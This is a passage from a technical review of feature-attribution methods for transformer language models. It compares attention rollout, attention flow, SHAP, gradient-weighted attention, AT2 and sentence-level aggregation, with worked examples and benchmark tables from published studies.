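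Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back through the layers to the original tokens. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one matrix of weights, *W*. It then accounts for the residual path by assuming that half of each position's new vector comes from its old one:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which assigns each position entirely to itself. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives the share of each final vector that comes from each input token. In effect, rollout multiplies the weights along every route from a token to the final position and adds up the routes. (A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities of pipes instead.)

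Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and compared the effects on the prediction with the attention scores. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement did not carry over to DistilBERT on film reviews, where the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

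"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout on a model where every token can attend to the whole text. It warns that rollout favours early tokens in models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose such a model reads "not good", and in every layer "good" gives a weight of 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to itself, while "not" can attend only to itself. After rollout adjusts for the residual path, the weights for "good" become 0.3 on "not" and 0.7 on itself. After two layers, the share from "not" is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. After 12 layers it is 1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 0.99, so rollout assigns almost everything to the first word, whatever the model predicts.

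*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a text-generating model with SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. *AtMan* also notes that rollout doesn't use the model's output probabilities. It would give the same scores for "positive" and "negative" as the next token, because it would compute both sets of scores from the same attention weights.

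### Raising attention on purpose

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights in language models directly. They were interested in function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, which might help a model carry information across a sentence. They added a constant δ to the match between each query and the keys of these tokens, before the softmax:

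$$\alpha'_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_j\right)$$

$B_j$ is δ for a function word or punctuation mark and 0 for any other token. With δ = 2, function words and punctuation marks received 16% more attention in OPT-1.3B and 24% more in Llama 3.2 1B.

If these tokens were useful because of the attention they receive, the change should have helped. It had no significant effect on GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter mainly because of the information in their vectors, not how much attention they receive.

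The evidence for this is limited. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and both Llama results come from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya verified the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also raised attention in every head and layer at once, so helpful changes in some heads could have cancelled harmful ones in others. They describe the outcome as behavioural but report it as a change in "degradation", which they define only as the decline of attention with distance, so it is unclear how closely these figures reflect the models' predictions.

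In a second experiment, Dangal and Shakya had each model read four sentences about made-up names, then tested whether it ranked the right name above the other three. With the relevant sentence 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 58.5%. Attention over that distance fell by 82% in OPT and 90% in Llama. The model that kept more attention at long range therefore did better, as one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya call the result the opposite of what the attention figures predict. Within each of these two models, however, accuracy rose with distance while attention fell. This counts against a simple link, though the spacing between the sentences also changed.

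### Where information can travel

Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information from one position to another, so the weights do show where information can go. Barbero and colleagues make this precise with an upper bound on how much the final vector at position *j* responds to a small change in token *i*:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

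The right-hand side multiplies the weights along each route through the *L* layers and sums these products over all routes, much as rollout does. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the total weight of all heads on one link, plus a term for the residual path. *C* is the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a change.

A token can have only a little influence if the weights are small along every route, but one with large weights may have a lot of influence or none, as the start marker in Gemma shows. The bound is loose because $C^L$ can be very large. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although replacing the token with a different word would change them.

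*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets rollout cautiously, as a description of how attention can pass information, not of how the model's vectors actually change. Finding out whether information did pass along a particular link requires blocking that link and running the model again.

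## How do SHAP and attention compare on the same model?

Attention weights limit where information can travel in a transformer, while SHAP scores measure how the output changes when tokens are missing. Researchers have compared them by asking whether attention scores can be the Shapley values of some game and by testing attention and removal-based scores on the same model.

### Can attention weights be Shapley values?

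*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) argues that attention weights cannot be Shapley values unless every token receives the same amount of attention. Shapley values must add up to the value of the full text (the efficiency property). If attention weights were Shapley values, the full text's value would therefore have to be the total attention, and each token's score would be all the attention it receives.

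Suppose that in one attention head, "not" gives itself a weight of 0.7 and "good" a weight of 0.3, while "good" gives "not" 0.6 and itself 0.4. "Not" then receives 1.3 in total and "good" receives 0.7. If one word is absent, the softmax puts all the weight on the other, so the total weight is 1 with one word and 2 with both. Each word adds 1 in either order, so both Shapley values are 1 rather than 1.3 and 0.7.

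The proof depends on the softmax redistributing the weights when a word is missing. If a coalition's value is instead the total attention its words received in the full text, "not" always adds 1.3 and "good" always adds 0.7, so those are their Shapley values. Any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of a game in which each player always adds its own number. The theorem therefore shows only that attention weights aren't Shapley values in one natural game, although the paper states this for all games. The paper's similar claim about leave-one-out scores is also too strong, because those scores equal the Shapley values in the earlier model where "terrible" and "awful" each add half.

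### Attention flow

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reach a more favourable result for attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers. The method finds the largest flow that the pipes can carry from the input tokens to the top layer, and scores each token by the flow through it. The value of a coalition, or set of tokens, is the total flow through its members. Tokens in the same layer have no pipes between them, so they argue that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. A token would then add the same amount to any coalition it joined, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

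Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) object in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that tokens in the same layer can still depend on the same limited capacity in later layers. Suppose tokens A and B can each send 0.5 to position C in the next layer, but C can pass on only 0.5. Whichever of A and B is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.25 each. But the algorithm may send 0.5 through A and nothing through B, because that is a maximum flow. A and B then get different scores despite having identical connections, which violates the symmetry property of Shapley values.

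Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute the flow only once, on the full network, so blocking a token only subtracts its share. On that reading, the scores are Shapley values, but only for a trivial game in which each player adds a fixed amount, regardless of which other players are present. The scores also depend on which maximum flow the algorithm returns.

Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a coalition's value as the sum of its members' flows. A and B then get 0.5 each, which restores symmetry, but the total of 1 is twice what C can pass on. They acknowledge that the link to Shapley values is trivial in this version. They also adapt the method to models that generate text from left to right. In these models, a token's position affects how many pipes it can use, so they rescale the flows to correct for this.

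All these games divide attention or flow, and none uses the model's output. Two sentiment models could have identical attention weights but different final layers, so that one predicts "positive" and the other "negative". Attention flow would give both the same scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe total flow as a reflection of the model's confidence, but they report no experiment to support this. The axioms also hold only in terms of flow. A null player is a token with no flow, and a token with plenty of flow may still have no effect on the prediction.

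### Tests on BERT classifiers

Eggen and colleagues compared SHAP with attention on BERT models that classify film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and news articles (AG News). BERT's classifier uses the final vector of the classification token, so they scored each word by the attention weight from this token to the word, averaged over all layers and heads.

They also tested a version that uses gradients. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class's logit *g* with respect to that weight, after setting negative gradients to zero, and averages over the *L* layers and *H* heads:

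$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell h}\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial g}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{\ell h}}\right)$$

The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better), with mask tokens in place of the removed words. Eggen and colleagues use a formula that gives different figures from a plain average, so these results are comparable only with one another.

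| Score | SST-2: comp. | SST-2: suff. | IMDb: comp. | IMDb: suff. | AG News: comp. | AG News: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

Raw attention closed about 40% to 70% of the gap between random scores and SHAP. Attention combined with gradients was competitive with SHAP. The two were within each other's margins of error on SST-2, SHAP did better on AG News, and each did better on one of the two IMDb tests.

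Eggen and colleagues present the gradient version as a Shapley value, but for a different game, in which each word always adds its own fixed value. They point out that the Shapley formula then only returns those values, up to a scaling factor. The improvement over raw attention therefore comes from the gradients. They also tried a game based on how strongly pairs of words attend to each other, where the formula does change the scores. The resulting scores had lower comprehensiveness on all three datasets (0.166, 0.125 and 0.102), but this game also leaves out the classification token's weights.

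SST-2 reviews of up to 15 tokens are short enough to compute Shapley values exactly. The exact values reached a comprehensiveness of 0.215, compared with 0.216 for SHAP and 0.209 for attention with gradients, so sampling error was not lowering SHAP's score on these short texts. The exact values probably benefit from using the same mask token as the test, but attention with gradients scored nearly as high without that advantage.

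The methods can highlight different words even when their test results are similar. For the review "complete lack of originality, cleverness or even visible effort", both methods highlighted "lack", but attention with gradients also highlighted "complete" and "of", while SHAP also highlighted "or" and "even".

An attention weight links two tokens, so it might reflect interactions between tokens better than single-token scores. In what they call a preliminary analysis of a few sentences, Eggen and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention weights and Shapley-based interaction scores. The gradients with respect to those weights correlated with the interaction scores more strongly, and in more layers and heads.

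### Tests on models that generate text

BERT is small and old, and the evidence on larger models is less direct. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of attention score on Llama 3.1 8B. It didn't test SHAP, but it did test integrated gradients, which, like SHAP, satisfies efficiency.

They replaced the vectors of selected tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token. The table shows the area under the curve for keeping only the top-scored tokens minus the area for removing them, on a percentage scale where higher is better. Known 1000 is a set of factual statements for the model to complete.

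| Score | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Average attention beat integrated gradients on all three datasets, but only barely on IMDb. It also did better on the Llama 2 and Qwen models tested. Mistral 7B was an exception, with integrated gradients scoring 28.4 and average attention 23.7 on the factual statements.

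The choice of attention layers can matter a lot. With Llama 2 on IMDb, average attention scored 31.9, while last-layer attention scored only 1.1, about as bad as random scores. With Llama 3.1 on the same dataset, the two scored almost the same, so a rule for choosing layers that works for one model may not work for its successor.

Jantsch and colleagues propose a method that starts from the direction that raises the correct token's logit and carries it backwards through the layers. It traces both the content that attention heads move between positions and the query and key matches that determine where the content goes. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the direction that reaches its position. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass.

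Its lead over attention was largest on IMDb, where the evidence for a rating is spread over many words. On SQuAD, where the answer is usually in one place, average attention nearly matched it. Raw attention therefore seems better at finding a single relevant passage than at weighing scattered evidence. However, the test replaces tokens with zero vectors, so some of these differences may reflect how the models respond to these unusual inputs.

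SHAP's good results on BERT may not carry over to these models either. In their 2024 study of SyntaxShap, Amara and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring half of the words in sentences of 5 to 15 tokens. They measured how much the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens fell, so lower scores are better. The table gives the range over three datasets.

| Score | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
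|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 to 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 to 0.26 | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.68 to 0.79 |
| SHAP's partition method | 0.46 to 0.55 | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.27 to 0.36 | 0.50 to 0.64 |

Sampled Shapley values worked well on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on Mistral. Sampling error alone can't explain this, because noise would only move a ranking closer to random. Leave-one-out scores also did worse than random on Mistral, so the cause is probably something the two methods share, such as their reliance on how the model responds to missing words.

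SyntaxShap did best on Mistral. It builds each coalition down the sentence's grammatical tree, completing one level before taking words from the next, and adds a word only to coalitions that don't reach below that word's level. This leaves out many fragments, but a word deep in the tree can still join an empty text and be scored without the words above it. The scores also no longer satisfy efficiency. Amara and colleagues looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral's next word ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. A word can evidently have a large effect on the output even when the model handles its meaning badly.

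Neither study compared SHAP and attention directly. Together they suggest that the ranking from BERT, where SHAP scored well above raw attention, may not hold for newer models.

### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging treats every attention head alike, although heads do different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal using a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended to the field goal lengths, "27", "21" and "25", while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

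Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ that reflects how useful its weights are. The score of a token or passage *i* is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_i^{\ell h}$$

where $a_i^{\ell h}$ is the attention that *i* receives from the answer's tokens in head *h* of layer ℓ.

Suppose one attention head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "Texans" 0.1, while a second gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the heads gives 0.35 for "21" and 0.40 for "Texans", which puts the wrong word first. If the first head has a coefficient of 1 and the second a coefficient of 0, the scores are 0.6 for "21" and 0.1 for "Texans".

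AT2 learns the coefficients from removals, as follows.

1. Take 2,000 example prompts and the model's answers to them.
2. For each example, make 32 versions of the input in which each token has a 50% chance of being absent, with attention to absent tokens blocked.
3. Measure the probability of the original answer for each version.
4. Choose the coefficients so that the sum of the scores of the tokens that remain correlates as closely as possible with the log odds of the answer.

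This requires 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, AT2 can explain a new answer from the model's attention weights alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, an explanation took less than half the time of one run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with average attention, gradients and the method behind ContextCite, a regression fitted separately to each example using 32 to 256 removals. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring items, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did about as well as the regression did with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general set of instructions as when learned from the task itself.

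At 32 runs per example, the regression would use 64,000 runs after 2,000 explanations. AT2 therefore saves computation for someone who needs thousands of explanations of one model, but not for someone investigating a single odd answer.

AT2's success shows that attention weights contain information about which tokens an answer depends on. Average attention can fail because it mixes useful heads with irrelevant ones. The weights alone don't show which heads are useful, so AT2 has to learn this by removing tokens. The useful heads also vary by model. AT2's large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across layers in Llama 3.1.

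The comparison is weaker evidence about SHAP because the regression selects every coalition with equal probability, which makes its scores closer to Banzhaf values than to Shapley values. The tests also use the same kind of removal that AT2 and the regression learned from, which favours both over average attention.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of AT2. It adds up a separate contribution for each token, so it can't represent interactions between tokens. Attention also supports the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one selected. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and AT2 may give a high score to the evidence for "dog" even though the answer was "cat".

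### Reasoning models

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of SHAP and attention weights on a large reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The closest experiment, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model. They scored each part of its chain of thought, and any supplied text, by its influence on the final answer. The questions came from DROP, which requires reasoning about a passage, and from a set of opinion questions on world issues.

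AT2 again matched the regression with many removals and beat average attention and gradients. The study left out SHAP and every example in which the model had not finished within 4,096 tokens, so it doesn't cover very long chains of thought. Computation is one obstacle to including SHAP, because with 4,000 tokens as players, permutation sampling needs about 4,000 runs for a single order, most of them on long inputs. Using sentences as players would make the computation manageable, but the scores would then describe whole sentences.

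### Which method answers which question?

The methods differ in what they measure as well as in how well they do on tests.

| | SHAP | Attention weights | Attention × gradient | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a score measures | Average change in the output as the token joins | Share of a head's attention | Attention, weighted by its estimated effect on the output | Predicted effect of removing the token |
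| Negative scores | Yes | No | Not in the version of Eggen and colleagues | Possible |
| Cost per explanation | Many runs | One run | One forward and one backward pass | Less than one run, after 64,000 for training |
| Access to the model | Outputs only | Attention weights | Attention weights and gradients | Attention weights, and a way to block attention during training |
| Choice of output | Any number | None | Any logit | The text that the model wrote |

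The choice of method often depends on access. Users of a commercial model that returns only text cannot see its attention weights, so among these four methods they can use only SHAP or another removal method. People who run their own models may not have the attention weights either, because fast implementations of attention never store them in full. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recompute the weights they need from saved vectors, which is still faster than running the model again.

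SHAP can explain why a model wrote one word rather than another, such as "approved" rather than "rejected". The value function can be the log-probability of "approved" minus that of "rejected", so a positive score means that the token favoured "approved". Attention combined with gradients can explain the same kind of difference, using logits. Raw attention weights at the position where the model predicts the word are the same whichever word the user asks about.

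SHAP and attention can disagree about a token without either being wrong. A token with a lot of attention and a SHAP score near zero may be an attention sink, or it may raise the output in some coalitions and lower it in others, so that its contributions cancel. A token can also have a high SHAP score but get little attention from the last position if early layers have already copied its information elsewhere. In "not good", for example, a model might copy the effect of "not" into the vector for "good" in the first few layers. The last position could then attend mainly to "good", although removing "not" would still change the answer.

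Removing a token and running the model again shows whether the output depends on that token in that prompt. If other tokens might carry the same information, the user should also remove them all together. This takes only a few runs for a handful of suspicious words, so attention can be a quick way to choose candidates. But important tokens with low attention weights would not be tested, so a search for all the important tokens should include some removals that don't depend on attention.

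## Can token scores be added up for a sentence?

Readers of a long prompt usually want to know which sentence mattered. A program that has scored every token can add up the scores within each sentence, but the sum is generally not the Shapley value the sentence would get if the program kept or removed it as a unit. Together, the sums do account for the whole effect. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) scores words in the same way, summing the SHAP values of a word's pieces on the grounds that Shapley values are additive.

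### Three words in two sentences

Suppose a filter for customer emails outputs 1 if a text contains "parcel", "lost" and "refund", and 0 otherwise. An email reads "Parcel lost. Refund?" We call its two sentences A and B and ignore the punctuation.

| Players | "parcel" | "lost" | "refund" | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (Shapley) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Sentences (Shapley) | | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
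| Words grouped by sentence (Owen) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the players are words, the condition is met only when the last word joins. Each of the three words is last equally often, so each gets 1/3, and A's two words sum to 2/3. When the players are sentences, there are two orders, and each sentence comes last in one of them, so each gets 1/2. A's sum is larger only because A contains more of the necessary words. If A had 20 necessary words and B still had one, A's sum would be 20/21, but each sentence would still get 1/2.

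*False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives the general rule for votes that require everyone's consent. Each of *n* voters gets 1/*n*, and *k* voters who merge together get 1/(*n* − *k* + 1), which is less than their previous total. Merging can also raise the total. In the earlier email filter, "late" and "broken" scored 1/6 each but 1/2 as a single player.

Owen values give word scores that add up to the sentence's own Shapley value, provided the groups match the sentences. SHAP's partition method uses a binary tree, which can give different totals even if no branch splits a sentence. Suppose a text has three sentences, and the output is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each sentence gets 1/3 when the sentences are treated as the players, but a tree that pairs the first two gives them 1/4 each and the third 1/2.

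The interactions *m*(*T*) defined earlier show when the two calculations differ. Let *G* be the tokens of one sentence, and let *g*(*T*) be the number of sentences that the tokens in *T* come from. Then the sum of the token scores and the score of the sentence as a player are

$$\sum_{i \in G} \phi_i = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\, m(T) \qquad\qquad \phi_G = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} \frac{m(T)}{g(T)}$$

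Adding up token scores divides each interaction among sentences in proportion to how many of the interacting tokens each contains, while treating sentences as players divides it equally among the sentences involved. The two methods agree when all the interacting tokens are in one sentence, or when two tokens from different sentences interact. They differ when three or more tokens interact and some of the sentences involved contain more of them than others.

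The sum of A's token scores can even have the opposite sign from A's score as a single player. Suppose the output is −0.6 for A's two words together, 0.4 for all three words, and 0 for every other combination. A's token scores then sum to about +0.07, but its score as a single player is −0.1.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of features, and the groups are statistically independent, but they note that these conditions rarely hold in practice. In their simulations of a linear model, the calculations differed when the groups were correlated, but not when products of features from different groups were added, as the formula predicts for pairs. They used conditional replacements, under which correlated features can interact in the value function even if the model only adds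 them up.

The same mistake is common with tabular data, where programs often encode a category, such as a person's region, as several yes-or-no features. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a "common misconception" that these features' Shapley values add up to the category's score, and recommends Owen values instead. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) treats the yes-or-no features as one player. In its example, the sum of the separate features' values often had the opposite sign to the category's true score.

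### Sum, mean, maximum or absolute values

Programs also combine token scores in other ways. Suppose a model rates a hotel review as negative, and three of its sentences have the following word scores for that rating:

- "When it finally came, the soup we ordered was cold": 0.6 for "cold" and 0 for the other nine words.
- "Terrible service": 0.3 for "terrible" and 0.1 for "service".
- "Great location, dirty rooms": −0.5 for "great", 0.5 for "dirty" and 0 for the other two words.

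| Rule | Soup | Service | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The soup sentence ranks above the service sentence by sum and below it by mean. The location sentence comes last by sum but first by absolute values.

The sum is the only one of these rules that preserves efficiency. Neutral words don't affect it, but many small scores can add up to a large one, and opposing words cancel out. The mean penalises length, so shortening the soup sentence to "Soup cold" would raise its mean from 0.06 to 0.3 if the scores stayed the same. The maximum finds a single decisive word and ignores everything else, and longer sentences have more chances of containing one large score by accident. Absolute values reveal opposing words that the sum hides, but sampling errors no longer cancel out,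 so a long sentence of irrelevant words can get a high score from noise alone.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores over every pair of tokens in which one token belongs to an earlier sentence and the other to a later sentence. It also points out that removal-based methods can avoid aggregation by removing whole sentences.

How token scores are combined may matter little when one part of a prompt is clearly decisive. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave six language models worked examples that fitted two possible rules, plus one example that settled which rule was right. They summed the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example scored highest. Taking the maximum token score instead, or scoring each example's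 tokens as a coalition, gave mostly similar results. Erasing a whole example at once generally worked best, which they consider unsurprising because a model cannot solve the task without the decisive example.

The rule for combining token scores made more difference in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025). Their system, which is not based on SHAP, scores how much each source document contributes to each token of an answer. It cites a document for a sentence if the score exceeds a threshold for more than 75% of the sentence's tokens. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this rule had an overall score of 70.9, compared with 69.3 for the mean and 67.8 for the maximum. On QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, the maximum did better than the mean (47.3 to 45.6) and almost as well as the 75% rule (47.6). The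 overall score combines correct answers, appropriate refusals and supported citations, so it measures how useful the system is rather than how faithful its token scores are.

### A segment score for reasoning traces

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, use two numbers per segment instead of one. They split a model's chain of thought at transitions such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then use integrated gradients to score each token's influence on the correct answer. For a segment with *N* tokens and scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$, they compute

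$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_i |s_i|}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_i s_i\right|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Dividing by √*N* is a compromise between the sum and the mean. If all tokens have equally large scores, a segment four times as long has twice the strength. Consistency is 1 if all the scores have the same sign and 0 if they sum to zero.

The program keeps the strongest segments, in order, until they account for 70% of the total strength. It then discards any with a consistency above 0.8. Wang and colleagues argue that segments with nearly uniform signs often contain shallow explanation or badly mistaken reasoning, while mixed signs suggest that the model is weighing possibilities and correcting itself.

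This rule would work poorly on the hotel review, because it would keep only the location sentence, whose word scores cancel out, and discard the plain complaints about the service and soup. The location sentence has a strength of 0.5 and a consistency of 0, while the service and soup sentences have strengths of 0.28 and 0.19 and a consistency of 1. The rule is designed to select training material from reasoning traces, and high consistency is no reason to consider a sentence unimportant in other texts.

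Wang and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning models on only the selected segments, which made up about a third of all segments and 45% of the tokens. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six sets of mostly mathematical questions. The model always chose the most likely next token.

| Text used for training | Accuracy (%) | Average answer length (tokens) |
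|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.8 | 16,520 |
| Random segments | 45.1 | 15,138 |
| Tokens with the highest signed scores | 45.2 | 14,747 |
| Tokens with the highest absolute scores | 46.1 | 14,612 |
| Segments with high strength | 46.9 | 14,715 |
| Segments with high strength and mixed signs | 46.9 | 13,506 |

Absolute scores worked better than signed ones, and whole segments worked better than separate tokens. The consistency rule shortened the answers but did not improve accuracy. The differences are small and depend partly on a few questions. Compared with training on everything, the method raised accuracy from 26.7% to 40% on AIME24, which has only 30 questions, and lowered it from 70% to 60% on another small set. When the model picked its tokens at random, the method improved average accuracy only from 50.9% to 51.7%.

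Better training results are also indirect evidence about attribution, since text can be useful for training without having caused the original answer. Wang and colleagues check attribution more directly by adding the segments one at a time and measuring how often the model then answers correctly. The selected segments increased this rate more than the others did.

### From sentences to words with MExGen

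Scoring sentences directly avoids the choice of aggregation rule, but it doesn't show which words matter. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, introduce MExGen, which starts with large units and splits only the most important ones:

1. Split the text into sentences, run the model with some of them deleted, and score each sentence.
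2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
3. Select up to *k* of the highest-scoring sentences, leaving out any below a set threshold.
4. Split the selected sentences into phrases or words, and score the resulting mixture of units.

For a text with 40 sentences of 20 words each, scoring every word by leave-one-out requires 800 shortened prompts. Scoring the 40 sentences first, then splitting the top three into words and scoring those 60 words along with the 37 remaining sentences, requires 40 + 60 + 37 = 137.

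As in TracLLM, opposing effects within a unit can cancel out, so the program may never split "Great location, dirty rooms". The program also favours positive scores when it selects units to split, so it will usually leave whole a sentence that counts strongly against the output.

MExGen can use leave-one-out scores, C-LIME or L-SHAP. The last two are variants of LIME and SHAP that need less computation. Both limit how many units they remove at once, and L-SHAP removes only units near the one it is scoring. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested all three methods on summaries of news articles (XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail) and on questions about short passages (SQuAD). They deleted the highest-scoring 20% of tokens step by step and measured how far the output moved from the original. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Higher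 is better, and the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and dataset | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | SHAP's partition method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, XSUM | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, XSUM | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat the partition method in seven of the eight combinations, the exception being Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, although the partition method was allowed at least as many runs of the model. Leave-one-out was nearly as good as the other two versions, so most of the improvement probably comes from using linguistic units and splitting only the important ones, rather than from averaging over coalitions. The test may favour MExGen because both delete text.

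Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two language models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary each model had written. On XSUM, Granite 3.3 8B's own ranking had an area of 9.5, compared with 18.9 for C-LIME based on log-probabilities. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer to C-LIME on CNN/Daily Mail, where its own ranking had an area of 13.5, compared with 14.1 for C-LIME and 13.5 for leave-one-out.

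In a survey, 88 machine learning practitioners compared explanations of ten summaries. They judged explanations based on the similarity of the output texts more faithful than those based on log-probabilities, by 57% to 35%. But in the automated tests, the log-probability explanations did well whichever measure the test used. The survey therefore mainly measures plausibility, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that it records participants' perceptions rather than faithfulness.

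### Sentences as players in classroom transcripts

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a player in the Shapley calculation instead of adding up token scores. The study used transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons, divided into 6,005 segments of 15 minutes each. An expert had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7. The researchers trained on 4,775 segments and tested on the other 1,230.

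Bueno and colleagues fine-tuned eight encoder models (versions of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) to predict the rating. These models turn each sentence into a separate vector and then combine the vectors, and SHAP scored each sentence's vector as one player. They also prompted nine large language models to rate the segments and list the ten most influential sentences, but did not compute SHAP scores for these models.

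They then deleted the top ten sentences one by one and recorded how far the predicted rating fell. The table shows the total fall for the six models they also tested with random sentences of similar length. The last column gives the standard deviation of each model's ratings.

| Model | Source of the ranking | Top ten deleted | Random ten deleted | Spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
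| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | Its own list | 0.39 | −0.04 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own list | 0.17 | −0.08 | 1.60 |
| Mistral Small | Its own list | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

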